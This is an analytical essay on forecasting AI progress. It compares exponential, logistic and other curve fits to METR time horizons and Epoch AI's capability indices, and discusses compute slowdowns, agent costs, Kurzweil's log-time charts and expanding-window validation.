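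Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much the experiments help, and φ measures how much harder ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^φ. This rate stays constant only if A^φ grows as fast as E^λ, in which case ln A grows λ/φ times as fast as ln E.

They then note that OpenAI's total research compute and its models' horizons both grew exponentially from about 2019 to 2025. Within the model, this implies that the horizon is a power law in effective compute, with some exponent γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then

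growth of ln(horizon) = γ·(1 + λ/φ) × growth of ln(compute).

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ. These values give a multiplier of about 0.89, which fits their observation that OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

Comparing models of different sizes within a family provides a check on the power law, because their algorithms are nearly the same. In Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in log horizons within the groups compared, and for 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. But most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat at the top of the range.

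The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the compute growth they need falls in the slow period. For example, if the growth rate halves two years from now, a milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, and one that was six years away arrives four years late. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are longer still, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

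Historical data can't confirm that compute drives the horizon, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have proportional growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff has also grown steadily, by about 60% a year. Adding staff to the model makes little difference if it keeps growing at that rate. In that case, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

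Automating AI research could matter much more. The slowdown model explicitly excludes a software-only singularity, a runaway loop in which AI systems improve algorithms without extra hardware. Kwa and colleagues expected compute limits to slow the growth of horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms partly offsetting this, but they also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Joel Becker, who co-wrote the slowdown model, later wrote in *Straight lines on graphs* that AI would probably reach remarkable milestones before a slowdown had time to matter. The forecast is best read as conditional on compute remaining the bottleneck.

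### Rising costs and larger tasks

METR's chart has no cost axis, and METR runs each model until more spending stops helping. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), worries that the trend may come to resemble Formula 1, showing what is possible but not what is practical. He examines hourly cost, which is the price of running a model on a task at its 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, hourly cost stays the same and AI is no less competitive with human labour. If costs grow faster than horizons, extrapolating METR's trend gives dates when AI can do the work but few people would pay for it.

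Ord read hourly costs off METR's chart of horizon against spending for several models. At their cheapest points, o3 cost about $40 an hour and Grok 4 about 40 cents, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits, to $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240 in total, roughly 25 times the $10 cost of a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long.

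Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs, but the evidence is thin. The chart covered only a few models, and METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, which probably made them look too expensive. The method may also be biased. A budget large enough to bring out a model's full horizon has to cover its successes on tasks much longer than that horizon, so dividing the budget by the horizon can overstate the cost of a typical task. Ord called the evidence moderate in the essay, but weak evidence of a noisy trend in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*.

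Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model's costs can rise because it spends more on the same task or because it takes on larger tasks. A model that spends $1 on a one-hour task and $8 on an eight-hour task spends eight times as much on the larger task, but the same fraction of what a person would cost. Greenblatt would therefore plot horizon against cost as a fraction of human cost. On that chart, a model that does larger tasks at the same fraction of human cost moves straight up, while a model that improves by using more compute per hour of work also moves right. Only the second kind of progress reaches a limit, when the AI costs as much as the person.

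Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The essay's charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they don't settle the question. The distinction alone doesn't refute Ord either, because Ord's hourly cost is already divided by human time. A constant hourly cost on Ord's chart is a constant fraction of human cost on Greenblatt's. They disagree about whether that fraction has been rising.

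The other reply is that the price of a given capability falls quickly after a model's release, whereas Ord's figures describe models that were near the frontier when they came out. On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given capability generally falls five- to tenfold each year. It adds that the true fall may be smaller, because many of these savings come from small, cheap models that tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

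Because costs fall at such rates, a cost gap can be expressed as a delay. In January 2025, Ord assumed that costs fall by a factor of four each year and concluded that o3's ARC-AGI result would take about five years to become 1,000 times cheaper. Epoch AI's range implies three to just over four years. At Epoch AI's rates, an AI that first does a task at ten times a person's wage would match that wage 12 to 17 months later. A constant delay shifts the trend line for affordable work to the right without changing its slope. The slope becomes shallower only if each new frontier model starts out more expensive, relative to people, than the last.

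### Logarithmic time

Changing which year counts as zero changes the shape of a line plotted on a logarithmic time axis, but not on a linear one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known example of a logarithmic time axis in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book predicting that machine intelligence would transform human life around 2045. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, on the book's website, each point is a milestone in the history of life or technology. The horizontal axis shows the years before the present, and the vertical axis shows the years until the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic, and the milestones fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between them getting shorter towards the present.

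The line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before his book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be about a week apart. Kurzweil replied that a line on a logarithmic time axis shouldn't be extended, that such an axis can't reach into the future anyway, and that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told another critic the same thing, adding that a straight line can support a forecast only if the time axis is linear and nothing is about to stop the growth.

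The rule is sound, but Drum's result also casts doubt on the chart as evidence about the past. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*, a 2006 blog post, shows how a list maker can produce the line even if history did not accelerate. Suppose someone picks one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each 90% of the earlier event's age. When gaps are a constant proportion of age, they form a straight line with a slope of 1 on two log axes. If the line continued toward the present, the gaps would be weeks for events a month ago and seconds for events a minute ago.

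People may choose events this way unintentionally, because they remember the recent past in more detail. The post's example is a modern list maker who reduces a whole century to "the Reformation" but gives the twentieth century radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons and the transistor. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800. That is true if the list maker of 1800 favored recent decades just as much. If the list is fixed, however, the line bends when "now" moves. A century later, the gaps between the four events above would be 89%, 82% and 45% of the earlier event's age.

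The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) that Kurzweil's milestones might be an arbitrary selection. One of Kurzweil's charts used a list by the physicist Theodore Modis, who tried to reduce the arbitrariness by combining many people's lists. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) updates the exercise with 128 milestones from sources that include the astronomer Carl Sagan, a Nobel-winning biochemist and ChatGPT. Modis sorts the milestones into periods that get geometrically longer further back in time and treats each cluster as one major event. Combining sources makes the list less personal, but sorting it into such periods tends to space the clusters geometrically, which is the pattern in dispute.

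Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, defends the pattern. Korotayev fitted Modis's earlier list with the hyperbola

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year),

which had an R² of 0.999. A list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently gave a similar curve with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev doesn't expect infinitely fast change at either date and thinks that they more likely mark the start of a slowdown. The agreement makes it unlikely that one person's taste produced the curve. It is weaker evidence against a habit that all list makers share, a possibility that Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, raised about a similar series. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, found that the intervals between notable events seemed to be shrinking to zero within decades, and wondered whether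 this was a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past.

Events after the list was drawn up are a better test, because its author could not have chosen them to fit. Modis writes in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that extending the original list exponentially implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The only new entry since the 1990s in Modis's 2025 list is AI, dated 2023.

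## Fitting an exponential or a sigmoid

Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth in METR's time horizons. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania instead fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months earlier. They accepted that exponential growth might continue, but argued that the data supported a plateau about equally well.

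A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so a fit that puts this point in the past implies that the curve can double only once from there. METR's nearest measurements, as tdo recorded them, were 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 110 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve must therefore have passed through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes. If the curve was right, no model would ever have a horizon much above that.

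The data did show a slowdown, on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. Between o1 in December 2024, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, and o3, the horizon grew by 0.40 minutes a day, or one doubling every 107 days. Between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reached 162 minutes in November 2025, it grew by 0.32 minutes a day, or one doubling every 266 days. The dispute is about how much weight a forecaster should give those seven months.

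### Errors in minutes and errors in logs

Both teams used least squares, which picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Kwa and colleagues measured the errors in log horizons, while Ge and colleagues measured them in minutes. Suppose a curve is 20% too high at horizons of both 300 minutes and 10 minutes. In minutes, the errors are 60 and 2. Their squares are 3,600 and 4, so the error at 300 minutes counts 900 times as much. In logs, both errors are ln 1.2, or about 0.18, so they count equally.

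A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27.37, or a total of 411 across the 15 models. Giving GPT-2 a horizon of one minute instead of two seconds, which is thirty times too long, would add less than 1 to that total. In a fit to the logarithm of the horizon, the same error would count as much as about 350 errors of 20%.

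To climb from 100 minutes in June to 162 in November, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes has to double about every 80 days in its early phase. Extended backwards, the curve implies a horizon of about ten seconds for GPT-4, released in March 2023, when METR measured about five minutes. For GPT-2, it implies less than a thousandth of a second. These figures are a rough reconstruction, but no plausible adjustment to the ceiling would bring them close to the measured values. The logistic curve fits the models released since about the middle of 2024 but fits those from the previous five years badly.

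The pattern of errors in METR's data is a reason to fit the horizons in logs rather than in minutes. Ordinary least squares works best when every point is about equally uncertain, but METR's uncertainty is closer to proportional to the horizon. According to METR, the choice of tasks alone often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. An error of that kind is about the same size everywhere on a log axis, while on a linear axis it ranges from a couple of seconds for GPT-2 to a couple of hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

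Forecasters have some reason to give recent models more weight, because they care more about where the trend is going than about what GPT-2 could do. They can do this on a log scale by dropping the older models. When Kwa and colleagues used only models from 2024, they got a doubling time of 143 days instead of 207. Readers can see which models such a fit leaves out. A fit on a linear scale of minutes appears to use all 15 models, but the early ones sit so close to zero on its chart that readers can't see how badly the curve misses them.

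### The table of errors

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error in minutes. Three are versions of a model with two components, one for base models and one for reasoning. The last column here is the square root of that error, which is easier to picture.

| Curve | What the fitting method minimised | Mean squared error | Square root, in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
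| Single logistic curve | Squared errors in minutes | 27.37 | 5.2 |
| Two components, both sigmoids | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 203.69 | 14.3 |
| METR's exponential | Squared errors in logs | 339.93 | 18.4 |
| Two components, both splines | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 511.80 | 22.6 |
| Two components, both exponentials | Misfit to passes and failures on tasks | 2,874.67 | 53.6 |

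The single logistic curve has by far the lowest value in the third column, but it is also the only one of the five fitted by minimising that quantity. The natural comparison would be an exponential fitted the same way, in minutes, which the table doesn't include. It would have scored at least as well as METR's, and almost certainly better.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They warn that the different loss functions (the quantities that the fitting methods minimise) make the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the same AI models they had used to fit it. Their curves also have more adjustable constants: three for the single logistic curve and six for the version with two sigmoids, compared with two for METR's exponential. Adding a constant to a curve cannot worsen its best fit to the data used to fit it. The exponential is a special case of the logistic curve,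 with an infinitely high ceiling, so if both curves minimise the same error on the same points, the logistic curve can never fit them worse.

The three versions with two components do share a loss function, so comparing them with one another is fairer. But when error is measured in minutes, most of it comes from the last few models. The total squared error is 15 × 2,874.67, or about 43,000, and a single miss of 208 minutes would account for all of it. The result shows that the exponential version was far too high or too low somewhere near the end, but it is weak evidence about whether growth had been exponential until then. Testing that would require fitting the rival curves on equal terms and evaluating them on held-out data.

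### How well a ceiling hides

Ge and colleagues could have corrected the unit of their errors by working entirely in logs, but that would not have removed the difficulty of finding a ceiling from early data, which can't be fixed.

Long before the inflection point m, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic formula, y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), is negligible beside the other term, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential

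E = L·e^(k(t − m)).

Dividing one by the other gives

y/E = 1/(1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − y/L.

The logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. The gap is 1% at 1% of the ceiling, 10% at 10%, and 50% at the inflection point.

A gap of 10% is tiny on METR's chart. With a doubling time of 207 days, it is equivalent to releasing a model a month late. Yet a curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 3.2 of its early doubling times from the inflection point, or less than two years at that pace. The gap is even harder to see in practice, because forecasters don't know the matching exponential in advance. They fit an exponential to the same points, and the fitted line tilts slightly to follow some of the bend.

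Measurement error makes it even harder to tell an exponential from a sigmoid, though perhaps not by as much as METR's wide intervals suggest. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are strongly correlated between models. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which shifts the whole curve on a log axis without bending it. Only errors that affect models differently can make a ceiling appear or hide one. But these errors can be large enough to do so, as shown by the 40% drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon when the public tasks are removed.

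It takes very little to change the estimated ceiling. Three equally spaced measurements are enough to determine a logistic curve. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the reciprocals of the three measurements, then

1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²)/(u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂).

Suppose three models come out a year apart and growth is exactly exponential. If the first two have horizons of 10 and 30 minutes, the third should have a horizon of 90 minutes. The table shows what the formula gives if the third measurement is slightly off.

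| Third measurement | Error | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 minutes | −20% | 170 minutes |
| 81 minutes | −10% | 370 minutes |
| 85.5 minutes | −5% | 770 minutes |
| 90 minutes | none | No ceiling |
| 94.5 minutes | +5% | No ceiling, and infinite about two years later |

Depending on its direction, a 5% error produces either a plateau at under thirteen hours or a singularity. More data points are of limited help, because points far below the ceiling look exponential whatever the ceiling is.

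METR gives this instability as a reason for not fitting logistic curves, since small differences in data from only the left side of the curve yield "wildly different asymptotes". This seems to me a good reason not to trust any fitted ceiling, but it doesn't support METR's other statement, that a logistic curve fits the data poorly, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits almost exactly as well as an exponential.

 

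The same problem affects curves other than the logistic. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using Bayesian item response theory, compared four shapes for the growth of ability: linear, quadratic, a power law and one that levels off. All four fitted METR's results equally well, but their forecasts differed by years. If ability grows linearly, and the horizon therefore exponentially, models reach a horizon of 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033. If ability grows quadratically, they reach it between July 2028 and March 2032.

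### A ceiling on hours or on doublings

Ge and colleagues put the ceiling on the horizon itself. A forecaster could instead fit a sigmoid to the logarithm of the horizon, or to an ability score such as the ECI, which rises roughly linearly with that logarithm. Both kinds of curve eventually flatten, but they diverge from the exponential at very different points.

If the ceiling is one working month (167 hours) and the curve starts from GPT-2's two seconds, a sigmoid in hours has its inflection point at 83.5 hours, half the ceiling. A sigmoid in log horizon has its inflection point at about 18 minutes, the geometric mean of two seconds and 167 hours, because that is halfway up in doublings. Past that point, each doubling takes longer than the last. Frontier models passed 18 minutes in 2024, and their horizons have not doubled more slowly since, so METR's chart is good evidence against this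 log-horizon sigmoid. The chart is hardly any evidence against the sigmoid in hours, because at Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours that curve would be only 7% below the exponential it follows early on.

Fitting a sigmoid to the logarithm of the time horizon can also produce absurdly high forecasts. If the sigmoid is symmetrical and has not yet begun to slow, it has at least as many doublings ahead of it as behind it. Opus 4.6 is about 14 doublings above GPT-2, and another 14 would bring the horizon to more than a century of working time. This forecast depends entirely on the assumption of symmetry, and nobody has offered a reason why AI progress should be symmetrical.

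An AI's capability could level off while its time horizon does not. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to complete every task human experts can, however long, at the required success rate would have an infinite time horizon. Even if capability stopped improving at that point, a chart of time horizons would show a vertical line. A curve fitted to time horizons is therefore direct evidence only about whether the horizon will plateau, which is a separate prediction from a plateau in capability.

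### Base models and reasoning as two sigmoids

A single logistic curve has no explanation for why growth should stop at 200 minutes. Ge and colleagues offer one in their model with two components:

h = γ₁·b(t)·(1 + γ₂·r(t)).

Here b is the ability of base models, r is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without reasoning training), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the preferred version, b and r are both logistic curves. The fitted inflection point of b is 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model, and that of r is 6 June 2026, four months after the paper. On this account, gains from bigger models and more data were fading when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing. Once the gains from reasoning fade too, the horizon would stop growing unless somebody finds a technique of similar importance.

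The account is plausible, but the data can only weakly support it. Every model in the sample from o3 onwards is a reasoning model, so the later part of the base curve isn't based on direct measurements of base models. The inflection point of the reasoning curve was still in the future, so the fit had to estimate the ceiling from the lower half of the curve, which makes the estimate unstable. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two curves is an assumption that needs testing.

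They also prove that if k sigmoids have evenly spaced inflection points, their product grows exponentially before the first of these points, more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all afterwards. The product grows at rate k when every component is growing at rate 1, and each component that levels off lowers that rate by about 1. With three components, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. The doubling time therefore lengthens at every stage, but METR's chart doesn't show this gradual slowdown. The doubling time for the 2024 models was shorter than for the whole period since 2019.

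The fitted model avoids this by representing reasoning as 1 + γ₂r, which has no effect until reasoning exists and then multiplies the horizon by a fixed amount. A series of such techniques can produce steady exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving. If each eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, and a new one arrives every two years, the horizon doubles every 7.2 months on average, close to METR's long-run figure. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites airspeed records as a historical case, in which jets replaced propellers.

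Irregular arrivals would leave flat stretches, and METR's chart may contain one. In its current figures, GPT-4 in March 2023, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 all have horizons of about four minutes. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both among the 15 record-setters, came out before o1-preview, so reasoning didn't end that pause.

If growth comes from stacked sigmoids, the same past growth could therefore be followed by a plateau after the current technique or by decades of further doublings, depending on what researchers discover next. Ge and colleagues agree that curve fitting can't determine which will happen, and they leave the question to people who know the field.

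### What later models did to the curve

Evidence against the fitted plateau was available before the paper appeared. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues used data that ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released five days before Opus 4.5. If growth since o3 is measured to Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the slowdown disappears. The horizon grows by 0.89 minutes a day rather than 0.32, and doubles every 134 days rather than every 266.

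One model with a horizon above 200 minutes wasn't conclusive, since METR's 95% interval for that model, Opus 4.5, began at 109 minutes. Opus 4.6 was stronger evidence. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, then corrected a mistake in its fitting method and revised the estimate to 719 minutes. The table compares the ceiling of roughly 200 minutes with that figure and several less favourable ones. The lower end of the interval is from Cotra, and the other figures are from METR or follow from its percentages.

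| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Minutes | Multiple of the fitted ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's main figure | 719 | 3.6 |
| With the least favourable alternative success curve | 467 | 2.3 |
| Without the public tasks | 431 | 2.2 |
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 318 | 1.6 |
| With the largest correction for noisy task lengths that METR couldn't rule out | 288 | 1.4 |

Each of these is above the ceiling. Applying several corrections at once could give a result below it, but some would also shorten the older models' horizons and so lower the ceiling. Other corrections lengthen horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens them by 28 to 47%.

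The new point also removes the evidence for any nearby ceiling. The three-point formula applies to o1, Grok 4 and Opus 4.6 because they were released about seven months apart. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.8 over the first interval and 6.5 over the second. Because the growth factor rose, the formula gives no ceiling, even if Opus 4.6's horizon was only 318 minutes.

METR's original exponential also underestimated Opus 4.6, though by less than the logistic curve did. At one doubling every 207 days, o3's time horizon of 110 minutes would have grown to about 300 minutes by February 2026, less than half of what METR measured.

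Measurements since then are less precise, but they also count against the logistic curve. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it announced a 16-hour limit on reliable measurements, which is nearly five times the fitted ceiling. METR published results from a new suite in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week of 40 hours is twelve times the ceiling. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, but they would have to be twelve times too long for the horizon to fit under the logistic curve's ceiling.

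The model with two sigmoids has also fared poorly, though the evidence is less clear. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026, when the exponential reached about eight hours. The reasoning component had by then passed its inflection point, so it could at most double again, which suggests a plateau of around 16 hours, well below a working week. Researchers may have found another technique in the meantime, which the model allows for, but a model that can add a sigmoid whenever growth continues doesn't forecast a plateau.

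The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), and its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed. That is now wrong for the curve in the preprint. The abstract's call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts holds up much better, because the failure of one fitted plateau is not evidence that growth will continue indefinitely. If the horizon is now 40 hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 hours would be only 10% below the exponential it initially follows, a gap too small to see on METR's chart. If that exponential doubles every 3.6 months, the logistic curve would reach its inflection point in less than a year.

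## Comparing curves on later data

A curve can fit past measurements closely and still predict later ones badly. When the points mostly go up, almost any rising curve accounts for most of their variation, which gives it a high R². For instance, a straight line fitted to the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 10 has an R² of 0.93, but when extended to 20, it predicts 185 instead of 400.

Extra constants raise R² further, because they let a curve fit noise in the data as well as the trend. A parabola has three constants, so it can pass through any three points with different dates. GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro set consecutive ECI records between August and November 2025, with scores of 150.0, 150.3 and 153.1. The parabola through them has an R² of 1 and predicts a score of 196 for June 2026. The best-fitting straight line has an R² of 0.73 and predicts 158. Claude Fable 5, released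 that June, scored 162.

Held-out data can show when an extra constant doesn't improve predictions. METR's standard method gives each AI model two constants, a horizon and a slope. METR (2026) compared this with a version in which all models share one slope. It hid each family of related tasks in turn, refitted the curves to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The shared slope predicted better, apparently because estimating a slope for every model added more noise than information. For the 26 AIs that Nguyen and Fithian studied, sharing the slope cuts the number of constants from 52 to 27, and it improved predictions on 11 of their 12 measures. Some added flexibility can still help. Nguyen and Fithian's single shared spline predicted better than a straight line, although METR had no success with a separate spline for each model.

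Those tests concern how success falls as tasks get longer. They can't assess the trend over time because the method doesn't use release dates. Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical" and don't challenge it. To test a trend line, a forecaster has to fit it without the later models and then compare its predictions with their results.

### Expanding-window testing

An expanding-window test imitates a forecaster who updates a trend line as new models come out:

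1. Fit each candidate curve to the models released up to some starting date.
2. Extend the curves and record how far they miss the models released afterwards, for example over the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, refit every curve and predict again.
4. Continue to the end of the data, then average each curve's errors.

The usual error metric is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. It has the same unit as the measure being predicted, so an error of 2 on the ECI means the predictions are typically off by about 2 points.

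The table applies two such windows to the ECI records that reasoning models have set since September 2024, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Fitted to records up to | Curve | R² | Error over the next six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Line | 0.956 | 1.4 points |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Parabola | 0.968 | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Line | 0.964 | 1.8 points |
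| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Parabola | 0.967 | 3.1 points |

Both times, the parabola fits better but predicts worse. The parabola fitted in August peaks at 152.6 in late April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

A penalty for extra constants wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Under a common one, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), another constant improves the score with six points only if it reduces the squared error by more than about 26%. The August parabola reduced the error by 29%, so it would have scored narrowly better than the line.

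### Epoch's acceleration study

In April 2026, Epoch AI used expanding windows to test whether AI progress had sped up. The study covered four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to take it back to March 2022
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5
- an index built from results on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark

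Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. The last column of the table translates them into hours for METR's data.

| Curve | Formula | Constants | Meaning for the time horizon in hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global linear | a + bt | 2 | Exponential |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | 4 | Two exponentials with different doubling times |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a break | 2 or 4 | Exponential whose doubling time may change once |
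| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | 3 | Doubling time shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 3 | Growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | 4 | Superexponential, never infinite |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | 3 | Double exponential |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 | Infinite at t₀, with even the logarithm going to infinity |

Epoch took the logarithm of the horizon before fitting any curves, so its "exponential" is a double exponential in hours. If that curve predicted later data better than the line, it would be evidence for much faster growth than a constant doubling time implies.

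None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and Epoch didn't allow the quadratic or log-augmented curves to bend downward. Epoch could still have found a slowdown, because the second line in the split or piecewise version could be shallower than the first. But it couldn't compare acceleration with the kind of plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted.

The starting dates depended on how much early data there was: January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. At each step, Epoch measured the error for the next model and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance so that it couldn't pick the window with the most striking result. It repeated the tests on all four of its selections of models. For two of them, the record-setters and the mainline releases, it calculated errors both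 per release and per day, which gave six rankings of the curves for each measure.

Epoch checked whether a ranking was stable by removing one model, or one continuous tenth of the days, at a time and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best performers. In a series of 20 models or fewer, a curve needs to beat the winner in only one trial to join. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test. It sensibly keeps several curves in the set when the data can't separate them.

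On three of the four measures (the ECI, the log horizon and the mathematics index), progress had sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On each individual measure, though, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

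A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML, unlike on the other three measures. Models taking WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may be smaller in fields where a computer can't do this.

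### A jump and a steeper slope

Unlike the piecewise line, the split allows a sudden jump, and this affects when progress appears to have changed. In an earlier analysis with piecewise lines, Epoch AI found that ECI growth had increased by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. For METR's horizons, it found a 40% increase in October 2024.

Epoch's September 2026 figures suggest one reason for the early date. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The jump of 4.7 points was equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. Extended backwards, the steeper reasoning line meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. A fit that requires the two lines to meet will therefore tend to place the break before the jump, even if nothing changed until September 2024.

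Reasoning may not be the only cause of the faster growth. Epoch notes that companies also began using more inference compute and more reinforcement learning within the same few months. Its label covers all of these changes, and release dates don't show how much each contributed. The bend in 2024 might also reflect a change in the measures.

### Hindsight and real forecasts

In an expanding-window test, each curve is fitted only to earlier models, but the people choosing the curves have already seen the later ones. In June 2024, nobody would have proposed separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, because OpenAI hadn't released o1. Epoch knew about the shift to reasoning models when it listed the curves to test, so the split benefits from knowledge that a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had.

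The scores also contain some hindsight, because Epoch's estimates for old models change as new benchmark results come in. In the data behind the earlier analysis, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Shifts of a point or two matter here because the errors being compared are about that size.

The six-month windows also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Fewer than four separate half-years passed between June 2024 and the study's publication, so the windows overlap and the same models count several times. One event, the arrival of reasoning models, probably accounts for much of the result. The study is good evidence that a single straight line from 2023 failed, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

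A forecast published in advance avoids hindsight. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. A steady trend from Opus 4.5's five hours to 20 hours at the end of December would have reached 12 hours in early August, six months later. Cotra concluded in March that the forecast had been much too conservative.

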